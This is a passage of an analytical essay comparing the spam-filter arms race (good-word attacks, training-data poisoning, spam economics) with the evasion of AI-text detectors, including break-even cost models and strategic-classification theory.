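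Spammers couldn't always get feedback. In a 2004 test, Graham-Cumming used hidden images to detect when the recipient opened a message, and he had to send one user 10,000 messages to find a small set of words that worked. Email programs can block this feedback by not loading remote images. An attacker with an account behind the filter doesn't need the images. Lowd and Meek thought that adding random errors to the filter's answers would do little to stop such an attacker, who could repeat each test and average the results.

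AI-text detectors often reveal more than spam filters did. For example, Substack shows percentages, GPTZero gives confidence levels, and LinkedIn plans to notify authors.

### What retraining did to good words

Good words stop helping spammers once the filter learns from the spam that contains them. Suppose a word appears in 2% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam, which gives it a weight of −0.7. If spammers use it until it appears in 4% of spam, its weight after retraining is +0.7, and adding it makes a message easier to block.

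Lowd and Meek tested this with attackers who used feedback to find lists of 1,000 words and added up to 100 of them to their spam. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam contained added words, and gave those messages extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

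This recovery is the best case for the operator because the simulated spammers kept using their old word lists and could not probe the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They called their experiment preliminary, and it covered only one round.

### Which tricks disappeared and which lasted

Laboratory tests show what spammers could have done. The best evidence of what they actually did comes from SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of rules that each look for a particular feature of spam. In 2006 Pu and Webb applied 495 of these rules to more than 1.4 million spam messages from the previous three years and tracked how often each feature appeared. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) reports that 236 of the features (48%) had fallen to zero or close to it by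 the end of the period, 64 (13%) persisted, and the other 195 fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages collected between 2003 and 2007. They classified 51% of features as extinct and 31% as persistent. These results are only roughly comparable with Pu and Webb's, who hadn't published their criteria, so Irwin and Friedman used their own. Their criteria also count a feature as extinct if it was absent for almost the whole period, so the 51% probably overstates how many tricks spammers gave up.

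Neither count shows whether filters made spammers abandon the tricks. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, came closer to answering this. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, and compared how common each feature was before and after the first release that tested for it. The messages came from spam traps, which are addresses set up to attract spam, so they show what spammers sent, regardless of what reached people's inboxes.

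| Feature of the message | Share of spam before the rule | Share of spam after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook-style message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a dynamic internet address | 1% | 7% |
| Sender's name mentions drugs | 1% | 8% |

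Most features became less common after a release began to detect them, but the table includes some of the clearest exceptions. Spammers may have kept the features they had more to lose by dropping. A spammer loses little by writing a subject line in lower case. But dynamic addresses are typical of home internet connections, so a spammer who sends mail through hijacked home computers can't easily avoid them. Similarly, a spammer who sells pills has a reason to mention them.

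The timing is also consistent with selection. Every release except the oldest performed best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of that sent in 2007.

But some of this decline would have happened even if spammers hadn't reacted to filters. SpamAssassin's developers wrote rules for tricks that were common at the time, and a trick noticed at its peak will tend to become less common afterwards, whether or not a filter detects it. Tricks that used HTML to obscure words became more common in 2003 and began a slow decline at the end of that year. Calais Guerra and colleagues treat the decline as evidence that filters drove these tricks out, but SpamAssassin's rule against them first appeared in June 2004. Other filters, including Bayesian ones like Graham's, may have caught them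 earlier. The record is consistent with selection by filters as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much of the change any one filter caused.

Old tricks also survived. In 2010 the newest filter release was the best match for about 60% of spam, and older releases matched the rest better. Some spammers were probably still using old mailing software. Others may have returned to old tricks on purpose, since each new release dropped rules that its developers considered outdated. Spam that best matched the 2007 release became more common again in 2010, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect spammers had noticed that the newer release detected it poorly. They therefore suggest combining old and new filters. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, Wang, Irani and Pu extended the record to 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and described spam as continually changing.

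### Poisoning the training examples

Retraining defeats good words by making them count as evidence of spam, but legitimate mail contains the same words, so it can also make a filter block legitimate mail. An attacker who causes this on purpose is poisoning the filter, or corrupting the examples it learns from so that it later misclassifies mail. Many people in the spam business also called good word attacks "Bayesian poisoning", although those attacks don't change the filter itself.

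In 2006 Graham-Cumming asked whether poisoning really happened. He noticed that two companies selling other kinds of filter claimed it worked, while a company with a Bayesian filter claimed it had little effect. He reviewed the published tests and tried his own attack, using spam messages whose body was a single made-up word. The filter he tested measured how common a word was in spam by dividing the number of spam messages containing it by the total number of spam messages, so adding many one-word messages made every real spam word look rarer. The filter also learned from every message it classified, without waiting for a person to confirm the label.

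Before the attack, the filter caught 99.80% of the 3,417 real spam messages. After 341,700 one-word messages, it caught just under 97%. The attack needed well over 3,000 extra messages to get each real spam message through, and it slightly improved the filter's handling of legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". He also reviewed a more worrying result by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who had added common English words to the spam that trained a filter. In one of their two tests, the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

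Five months later he helped to describe an attack on POPFile that took much less effort. Most filters count a word once per message, but POPFile counted every repetition. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) showed in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* that one common word repeated 1,000 times could outweigh everything else in a message, even if the word was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam. They estimated that a common word chosen at random would work 50% to 80% of the time.

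The user's correction made the damage worse, because marking the message as spam added 1,000 to that word's spam count. In a demonstration, the researchers took three words from a short, friendly email and repeated each one in a separate spam message. After a user correctly marked these messages as spam, POPFile's rating of the friendly email changed from almost certainly legitimate to almost certainly spam. Limiting how many times a word is counted per message would stop the attack, as would ignoring very common words.

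Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that poisoning could work without such a quirk. Their dictionary attack on SpamBayes used emails that contained tens of thousands of words. Training on these emails, correctly labelled as spam, made the filter raise the spam score of every ordinary word in them. When 101 attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter. A victim who turned it off would see all the spam it had been blocking.

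Their focused attack aimed to block one email. A company bidding for a contract, for example, could send the customer spam containing its competitor's name and products, so that the filter would later hide the competitor's bid. The researchers tested this on 20 randomly chosen emails, using an inbox of 5,000 messages. When they sent 300 attack emails and guessed 30% of the target's words, they changed the classification of 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew more about the target could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half of the words, the rate was 32%.

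These results seem to contradict Graham-Cumming's doubts because the researchers measured different kinds of damage. His tests mainly measured how much extra spam got through, while Nelson and colleagues measured how much legitimate mail was lost. An email stuffed with dictionary words is useless as an advertisement if the filter blocks it, but a poisoner wants the filter to block it and learn from it.

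The 2008 attack also depended on the assumptions that the attacker could get emails into the training set, that the organisation retrained regularly on everyone's mail, and that nobody removed strange messages first. The attack emails were very strange. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail. However, the attacker didn't need any false labels, and Nelson and colleagues expected that attack emails labelled as legitimate would be even more powerful.

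They tested two defences. One checks each email before the filter learns from it, by training a small filter with and without that email and comparing the mistakes on known messages. On average, each dictionary email made the small filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while an ordinary spam message added at most 4.4 such mistakes, so a simple cutoff identified every dictionary email in a small trial without rejecting any ordinary spam. But the check missed focused attacks, because they affected how the filter classified a future email that wasn't among the known messages.

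The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds after retraining, on the theory that an attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even when only 1% of the training messages were attack emails, SpamBayes labelled nearly all the spam "unsure", so the user still had to sort it.

### Poisoning in practice

The documented attacks on large email services relied on false labels. Web mail providers let users mark messages as "not spam" and retrain their filters on these votes. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large provider. They found that spammers used hijacked accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam", which let them keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. Their method identified 1.1 million accounts as possibly compromised.

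Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued the spammer Boris Mizhen and several of his companies for gaming its filters with phony accounts. An associate of Mizhen's replied that the messages weren't spam. Gmail was also a target. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on defences against abuse at Google, wrote that advanced spammers had made at least four large attempts to mislead its filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He gave no figures for how much extra spam got through.

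Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or small group can contribute to the training data. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed set of trusted examples before releasing it. He warns about false reports against legitimate content. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to bring down CNN's app in the app stores. He advises operators never to let reports trigger a penalty without first checking whether they are genuine.

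### How AI-text detectors could learn the wrong lesson

A detector that learns from user reports, as LinkedIn's models for generic posts now do, has the same weakness. A group of accounts could report a rival's posts in bulk, much as the bidder in the focused attack targeted a competitor. The classifier might then learn to treat the rival's usual topics and phrases as signs of AI, and later posts would lose reach. LinkedIn could use the posts its editors have labelled as the trusted examples that Bursztein recommends. But the focused attack got past a similar check, because a test on known messages can miss harm to one person's future writing.

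User reports can mislead a detector even when nobody is attacking it. Graham-Cumming noted in 2004 that people commonly reported legitimate newsletters as spam because they wanted to stop receiving them. Readers may likewise report a post as AI because they dislike it. Even careful readers usually can't tell whether AI wrote a fluent post, whereas email users could see that a drug advertisement was spam. Retraining relied on correctly labelled examples to restore Lowd and Meek's filters, so it is less dependable for AI text.

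Mislabelled training text causes the same problem. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of machine text and 0.5% of human text. A naive Bayes detector would give it a weight of ln 20, or +3.0, as evidence of AI. Suppose the developer then collects "human" examples from recent webpages without checking them, and 24% are machine-written, roughly the share of pages on which Visokay and colleagues found AI text. The phrase now appears in about 2.8% of the "human" sample, so its weight falls to +1.3 and the detector misses more machine text. If human prose ends up among the machine examples instead, typical human phrases become weaker evidence of a human writer, and false positives become more likely. Modern detectors are more complex than naive Bayes, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the error.

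A developer can avoid much of this contamination by using human examples written before ChatGPT's release. Those examples will gradually become less representative of how people write, especially if people pick up phrases from AI.

It is unclear whether anyone has deliberately poisoned an AI-text detector. The documented attacks by Mizhen, the Gmail spammers and the 4chan users targeted email filters or app ratings. An attack on a detector could also be hard to recognise from outside, because a drop in its catch rate looks much the same whether the cause is corrupted training data or a new language model that writes differently.

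## When does evasion pay, and what does the history of spam predict?

Spammers were in business, so disguising a message made sense only if the extra sales justified the effort. A writer who rewords machine text to keep an audience faces the same tradeoff. The economics of spam are unusually well documented because researchers infiltrated spammers' networks and bought goods from their shops.

### What a spam email earned

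In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's operators passed instructions to the sending computers through relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam as the instructions went through, so anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. The copy of the pharmacy site took no payments but recorded each visitor who reached the purchase page.

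Over 26 days, the computers on these relays received orders to send about 348 million pharmacy emails, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails, and the spammer would probably have had to split this equally with the pharmacy. Spam-for-hire services charged around $80 to deliver a million emails, so a spammer who paid for delivery would have lost about $76 on every million. Storm kept sending them anyway, and the researchers suspected that its owners were promoting the pharmacy themselves, in which case their main cost was the pay of two or three good programmers.

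The researchers estimated that the relays handled roughly 1.5% of Storm, so the whole campaign may have brought in about $9,500 on each active day, or $3.5 million over a full year. They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns. There were also only 28 buyers, and chance alone could have made that number 20 or 38.

The economists Rao and Reiley later used such measurements in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) to estimate that spammers and their merchants grossed about $200 million a year worldwide. They put the annual cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, or about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The ratio would be higher if the cost estimate also covered the whole world. Evasion can therefore do a lot of damage even when it earns the evaders very little.

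Better filters don't necessarily reduce the amount of spam that people send. Suppose a filter improves from blocking 90% of a campaign to blocking 99%. Only a tenth as many messages now reach an inbox, but a spammer who pays almost nothing per message can send ten times as many and reach the same number of people. This may partly explain why spam made up 80% to 90% of all email for several years (Conversable Economist, *Email Spam Declines?*, 2013), even though most large email services already used filters.

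### Which parts of the business were hard to replace

A spammer who gets an email past a filter still has to take payment and deliver the goods. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this business from the link in the email to the delivery in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, identified the shops behind the links for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders. A card issuer then helped them identify the banks that received the money.

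They judged each possible intervention by what it would cost the spammer to replace the lost resource, plus the sales lost in the meantime.

| What the spammer needs | How concentrated the supply was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | Often less than $1, from any of about 900 registrars |
| A web server | One Romanian provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | As little as $5 to $10 per 1,000 hijacked computers |
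| A bank that takes card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, setup fees and money held back by the bank |

The domain and server figures suggest that closing a few companies' services would have disrupted a lot of spam, but the spammers could have moved elsewhere cheaply. By contrast, few banks would knowingly take their payments. When Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering spam-advertised goods for another four months, they found only one new bank.

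Profits were also thin enough for such disruptions to matter. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, reported that direct costs took 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, which left a profit of 16.3%. If costs had risen by a fifth, the profit would have disappeared. The spammers who advertised these shops worked on commission, and the top 10% brought in about 80% of the revenue.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks might not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. A partial test began in November 2011, when brand owners started complaining to card networks about the accounts of shops that sold counterfeits. Researchers making test purchases from 40 sales programs compared 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had gone out of use without one.

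After a complaint, the program moved to a different bank in 69% of cases, compared with 45% without one. It stopped taking orders in 21% of cases, hardly more than the 18% without a complaint. So the complaints mostly forced sellers into expensive moves. A bank that lost a seller often kept the money it had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. Software sellers suffered most, because one large manufacturer pursued every new account they opened. A member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the pirated-software programs had closed.

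The sellers who survived evaded this pressure too. Two programs that sold software dropped the complaining company's products and kept selling other brands. Pharmacies switched to generic drugs, and some disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category code rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in mid-2012. Some shops asked for photo identification to keep out investigators, but this drove away far more business than changing a word in an email ever had. One affiliate reported completing only about 10% of orders.

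### Why less spam reached the inbox

Spam's share of email traffic started to fall in 2012. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) report in *Agentic AI* that much less spam now reaches inboxes at the major providers than in the mid-2000s. Better filtering alone could explain the change in inboxes. The fall in traffic suggests that sending bulk email had also become less attractive, although Conversable Economist raised the possibility that spam was just moving to other channels.

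Email services had several ways to make sending ten times as much spam less attractive, and one was to judge the sender. Blocklists record the internet addresses of computers that have sent spam, so that email services can refuse anything from them. During the Storm measurement, 81% of the sending computers appeared on a single blocklist. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive instructions, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. At most of the domains that Storm targeted, fewer of a computer's emails arrived after it was listed, though many small domains seemed to have no effective protection. Blocklists weaken the tactic because every computer that sends spam soon becomes less useful to the spammer.

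A spammer could still forge someone else's address because email's original design had no way to check who had sent a message, so the industry added authentication. The SPF and DKIM standards let the receiving service verify that a message comes from a server authorised to send for that domain. A third standard, DMARC, dates from 2012 and lets a domain's owner tell other services what to do with messages that fail the check. None of these standards detects spam. A spammer can authenticate a domain too, but will then damage that domain's reputation instead of using a better one.

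Filters also improved as email moved to a few large providers. Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo could train classifiers on mail from far more users than small operators had.

These measures strengthened each other, because a spammer's revenue is the number of messages sent, multiplied by the share that reach an inbox, the sales per delivered message and the money kept from each sale. If blocklists, filters and payment pressure each halved a different one of these, revenue would fall to an eighth. The measures overlapped in time, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. Gamba and colleagues argue that better classifiers can't explain everything that changed.

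### What cleaner inboxes cost

The best-resourced criminals adapted by moving from bulk spam to targeted fraud, according to Gamba and colleagues. In business email compromise, for example, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. They cite Rao and Reiley's article, which is too old to show how far the shift has gone since 2012, but the economics make such a shift plausible. A Storm email brought in less than a thousandth of a cent, too little to justify even a second of the spammer's time. A fraudster who hopes to steal $50,000 from one company can spend days on a single message and make it look nothing like bulk mail.

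Spam filtering has also harmed small and independent senders. They now struggle to reach inboxes and often can't find out why, because the large providers' classifiers rely on private data and the providers don't explain why an email failed to arrive. Volunteers ran the early blocklists under fairly open rules, with procedures for getting off the list. Critics documented cases in which a list blocked a whole range of internet addresses, cutting off a region or a provider rather than only the abusers, but they could argue about this in public. The main industry forum for delivery standards now restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

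Gamba and colleagues conclude that individual users got better inboxes while the ability to mount organised challenges to the filters collapsed. They leave open whether the improvement required that collapse.

### The break-even rule

A writer who considers evading an AI-text detector faces a simpler calculation than a spammer. Let V be what a text is worth to its writer at full reach, and L the share of reach that a flagged text loses. The detector catches unaltered machine text at rate q₀ and evasive text at rate q₁, and evasion costs c. The unaltered text is worth V(1 − Lq₀) on average, and the evasive text V(1 − Lq₁) − c. Evasion therefore pays when

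(q₀ − q₁) × L × V > c,

or in words, when the fall in the catch rate, times the reach lost to demotion, times the value of full reach, exceeds the cost of evasion.

If evasion lowers the catch rate from 94% to 30%, as assumed in the first section, and detected text loses 80% of its reach, evasion recovers 0.64 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the text's full value. If a humanizer charges 38 cents per 1,000 words, rewriting a 1,000-word article pays once the article is worth about 74 cents at full reach. If the humanizer charges 10 cents, the threshold falls to about 20 cents. For a website that earns $5 per 1,000 views, those thresholds equal 148 and 39 views. All of these prices are assumptions, and the thresholds change with the detector and the penalty.

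| Situation | Share of value recovered | Break-even value at 38 cents | Break-even value at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate falls from 94% to 30%, flagged text loses 80% of reach | 51.2% | $0.74 | $0.20 |
| The same detector, but flagged text loses only 25% of reach | 16.0% | $2.38 | $0.63 |
| Retrained detector: catch rate falls only from 94% to 80% | 11.2% | $3.39 | $0.89 |
| Model that is already hard to detect: catch rate falls from 20% to 4% | 12.8% | $2.97 | $0.78 |

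The last row resembles the position of someone who writes with Muse-Glimmer, since Pangram caught only about 20% of that model's abstracts. Such a writer has less to gain from a humanizer because most of the model's text already goes undetected.

Even in the least favourable row, evasion pays for any article worth more than $3.39, so the price of the service will rarely stop anyone who expects a real audience. The writer's time may matter more. If pasting in the text and checking the result takes three minutes, and the writer values their time at $20 an hour, the cost rises from 38 cents to $1.38 and the break-even value in the first row rises to $2.70. A company that publishes thousands of pages can automate this step, but someone who posts once a week for a few dozen acquaintances probably won't bother unless one of those readers might offer them a job.

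The rule also assumes that evasion doesn't make the text worse. In the first row, the evasive version keeps 76% of its reach and the original keeps 24.8%, so rewriting could cut the article's value to each reader by up to two-thirds and a free humanizer would still be worthwhile. The limit would be lower on a feed that ranks posts by engagement, because bad writing loses reach there too. Still, a heavy penalty for detectable text can make it profitable to publish worse text.

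Finally, a demoted writer can publish more, as spammers did in response to filters. An extra unaltered post earns 24.8% of V on average, while evasion adds 51.2% of V to an existing post. Publishing more is therefore the cheaper way to regain reach whenever a new post costs less than about 48% of what evasion costs, or 18 cents if evasion costs 38. A language model can write a post for less than that. The comparison assumes that every new post finds as large an audience as the last, which can't stay true for long. But a platform that penalises only the text, and doesn't limit how much an account can post, may end up with more machine text instead of better-disguised machine text.

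### Four predictions

If AI-text detection develops as spam filtering did, writers should drop surface signs first, because this takes almost no effort. Spammers largely gave up subject lines in capitals once SpamAssassin checked for them, but pill sellers kept mentioning drugs. Em dashes and the "it's not X, it's Y" formula are similarly easy to remove from AI text, but a lack of first-hand knowledge is harder to fix. LinkedIn has begun to penalise the formula, so posts there should soon lose it but contain no more new information than before. If the formula disappears just as fast from similar sites that don't demote AI text, newer models or changing taste are the more likely cause.

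Evasion will probably also become a cheap service. Spammers once did everything themselves, from sending email to shipping orders. By 2010 they could rent a botnet, buy hijacked computers by the thousand and leave payments and deliveries to an affiliate program, as Levchenko and colleagues describe. Humanizers already sell evasion as a service for text. Their price per 1,000 words will probably fall, and writing tools will probably start to include evasion as an ordinary feature. But specialisation doesn't always make a service cheap enough to use. In 2008 hired delivery cost about 20 times what the Storm pharmacy campaign could have paid for it. If detectors improve faster than humanizers, prices could rise or the services could stop working.

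As text becomes less informative, defenders should rely more on who is posting and how. LinkedIn already looks at the timing and volume of comments, and Google's policy on scaled content depends on how many pages a site produces and why. Researchers could test this by posting the same human-written text from new and established accounts. If the gap in reach grows over time, after adjusting for follower count, the platform is probably giving more weight to the account.

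This wouldn't end evasion, because accounts are for sale as well. Researchers once bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for around $5,000, or roughly four cents each. They built a classifier that recognised accounts registered in the same way, and Twitter used it to suspend millions. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were suspended on arrival, but two weeks later only 50% were, and the merchants hadn't changed their prices. A platform gains more from this approach if new accounts have little reach until they build up a history, which takes time to fake.

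Some honest writers should then lose reach to false positives. If platforms judge accounts instead, newcomers will have the most trouble, much as small email senders do. A writer with 50,000 followers can complain publicly about a demotion and perhaps get an explanation, but someone with 50 may never find out about theirs. To test this prediction, a platform would have to publish separate false positive rates for new and established accounts, or let researchers measure them. If both rates were equally low and appeals worked equally well for both groups, the comparison with email would have failed on this point.

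### Where the comparison breaks down

However spammers reworded an email, they still had to tell the reader what was for sale and where to buy it. SpamAssassin could therefore recognise the link in messages whose words Karlberger and colleagues had changed. A post written to attract attention has no such fixed part, because the writer can switch topics if one becomes suspicious. Some machine text does have to keep something, such as the affiliate links in an automated product catalogue, and a ranking system could use those as email filters did. Other machine text has fewer fixed features to detect than spam had, so ranking systems may move from judging text to judging accounts sooner than email filters did.

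Product spam depended on card payments, and three banks handled nearly all of them. A platform that shares advertising revenue with its writers controls the payments itself, so it can stop paying for mass-produced text without persuading any bank. But many LinkedIn posts earn nothing directly. Their writers want clients, a job or a reputation, which no single company can cut off. The break-even rule still applies to these writers, but V is hard to estimate and may be much higher than any advertising income.

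The people who evade detectors also have less in common than spammers did. Spam revenue was concentrated among a small number of professionals, so a determined campaign could put many of them out of business. Humanizer customers include students, search marketers and people who want help with English. Some may have written the text themselves and want to avoid a false accusation. Many will evade a detector only once or twice and won't send thousands of test messages to find its weaknesses, but a company can do that for them. Punishing them also does harm that punishing spammers did not, because some of them use AI in ways their readers would accept.

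Another difference is that spammers had to pay for their own improvements, while machine text can become harder to detect just because a developer releases a new model, as happened with Meta's models in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. Anyone who switched to the new model benefited without buying a humanizer or even knowing about detectors, so c in the break-even rule was zero. This also makes the first prediction hard to test, because surface signs can disappear everywhere at once when a popular model stops producing them.

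Email providers and their users both had little reason to want spam. But platforms may profit from machine text that holds people's attention, and some of them sell the tools that generate it. A platform might therefore choose not to use the measures that worked on spam, even if it could.

The second and third predictions hold up best despite these differences, because easy evasion and hard-to-detect models both push platforms towards judging accounts. The first is likely to come true whether or not ranking systems cause it, so its coming true would be weak evidence for selection without a comparison group.

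### When a detection contest helps an institution

We can use the economics to predict who will evade a detector, but not to decide whether the institution should want to stop them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders discuss that question in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (February 2026). They start with institutions that used to rely on the difficulty of writing to keep submissions manageable. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting new stories in 2023 because so many submissions were machine-written. Newspapers, courts, journals and lawmakers have the same problem, and many now use AI to sort AI-generated text.

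Schneier and Sanders think these contests do harm when they reward fraud or overwhelm the people who have to read everything. Everyone is worse off when courts fill with frivolous machine-written cases or universities promote researchers for papers they didn't write. But the same technology gives more people help that the rich have always been able to buy. A scientist whose first language isn't English no longer has to pay an editor, and a job applicant can get a CV polished for free.

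They judge a use of AI by how it changes the balance of power. A citizen who uses it to tell a legislator about their own experience may have little influence, and AI gives them a better chance of being heard. A lobbying firm that uses it to write thousands of letters in other people's names misrepresents the public and gives more influence to those who already have plenty. They want institutions to accept the first use and fight the second.

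A text detector is badly suited to telling a lobbying firm's letters from a citizen's, because the same model may have written both and they may get the same score. The detector may even favour the firm. At 38 cents per 1,000 words, the firm could have 10,000 letters of 300 words each rewritten to evade detection for $1,140. A citizen sending one letter may not know that the legislator's office uses a detector. If the office ignored flagged letters, it would miss the citizen's letter but still read the firm's.

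Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing, and they expect that defensive AI "will never achieve supremacy". They don't support this with measurements, and email shows that defenders can do a lot of good without supremacy. But they advise magazines that want only human work to accept submissions from authors they trust, and email providers made much the same change when they moved from judging messages to judging senders. Relying on trusted authors would protect *Clarkesworld* from a flood of machine-written stories, but it would also make it harder for an unknown writer to sell a first story there.

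The legislator's office has an easier task, since it needs to know only whether a letter comes from a constituent. It could confirm names and addresses, or telephone a sample of the supposed senders. A call would expose a letter sent in a stolen name, however human it sounded, without ruling out the citizen's letter, even if AI had written all of it.

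## What do economic models say writers will do?

The break-even rule compares machine text with a disguised version of the same text. Writers can also give AI a larger or smaller share of the work, edit their own prose until it passes the detector, admit that they used AI, or write something better. Economic models of these choices predict effects that the rule leaves out. For example, a detector can lead some people to use AI more, and a small drop in its accuracy can make hiding AI use profitable again.

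### Classification as a game

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers that judge people who know the rule and can change themselves to satisfy it. Early models treated spam detection as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues wanted a model that also covers cases such as university admission, where a good student and a good university both gain from the right decision.

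Their game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change some of his features before it accepts or rejects him. He scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus a deduction for any changes, so he will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever the deduction is less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to be correct for Contestant's original features.

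Hardt and colleagues use the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, parents could fill the attic with unread books. Suppose each book costs 0.05 on the game's scale, and the school wants families who own at least 100. If it sets the threshold at 100, a family with 61 books can buy the missing 39 for 1.95 and get in. If it sets the threshold at 139, a family with 100 books will still buy 39, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2 and won't bother. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, but many of them had to buy books that nobody will read.

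*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies in which classifiers that are harder to game also place a larger burden on the people they classify, and can be less fair to them. Similarly, a stricter AI detector may lead honest writers to edit prose that had nothing wrong with it.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature, such as removing a link to malware, which defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and their cost estimates were partly wrong. They advised against relying on keeping the rule secret instead, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did.

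### Gaming and real improvement

Some changes are what the evaluator wants, though Hardt and colleagues treat every change as gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who sees only test and homework scores. Studying raises both scores. Cheating raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score.

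Suppose an hour of study adds two points to each score, while an hour of either trick adds three points to one score. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it most. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of study raises the grade by two points and an hour of either trick raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. But if each trick added five points an hour, half an hour of each would add 2.5 points to both scores, and no weighting could make studying the best choice.

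Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can reward the effort it wants unless people can get better scores by shifting that effort into something else. They also prove that if any reasonable rule achieves this, a simple weighted sum of the scores does too.

If a feed penalises posts based only on their detector scores, writers can lower the score by rethinking a post or by disguising it, and many will choose whichever takes less effort. The platform can make rethinking more attractive by also rewarding something that disguising a post doesn't improve. LinkedIn's originality labels are an attempt to do this.

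Judging writers repeatedly also makes it easier to encourage improvement instead of gaming. In a single round, nobody improves if gaming takes less effort per unit than improvement does. But *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that an improvement can last into later rounds. If writers keep 80% of an improvement until the next round, and value that round at 80% of the present one, the effective effort of improving falls by 64%. Improvement can then take up to 2.8 times as much effort as gaming before it becomes impossible to encourage. The incentive to improve is therefore stronger for accounts that post every week than for applicants who submit one essay.

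In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is certain to work. Moving the threshold changes who does this, but the overall pattern depends on how hard each option is and how well it works. A platform that wants better posts may therefore gain more from making AI text harder to disguise than from making its detector stricter.

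### Choosing how much work to give to AI

Jagadeesan and colleagues, whose threshold rule appeared in the first section, add a choice that these models leave out. Their authors decide what share α of the work to give to AI, from none (0) to all of it (1). The draft m is a corresponding mixture of what the author would write alone and what AI would write alone. The author can then edit the draft into a final text z, mainly to reduce the trait that the detector measures. Each author maximises

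U = Q(z) − β·1[z₁ > ν] − γ(1 − α) − C(m, z).

Here Q is the quality of the text, and β is the penalty if the detected trait z₁ exceeds the threshold ν. Writing everything by hand takes extra effort γ, and C is the cost of editing to clean up the text. AI drafts always have more of the detected trait than the author's own prose. C is always greater than the quality that clean-up adds, so nobody does it unless there is a detector.

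Theorem 1 shows that a detector can increase AI use in this model. Suppose the detected trait is a stylistic quirk, and each unit of it lowers quality by 1. An author's own prose has one unit of the quirk and AI prose has two, but the AI text is 0.5 better in other ways and saves 0.4 in effort. The detector flags any text that still has the quirk. Removing the quirk takes 1.3 in effort for the author's own text and 2.1 for the AI text.

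| Option | Quirk | Other quality | Effort saved | Clean-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no detector | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| AI, no detector | −2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | −1.1 |
| By hand, cleaned up | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| AI, cleaned up | 0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.2 |

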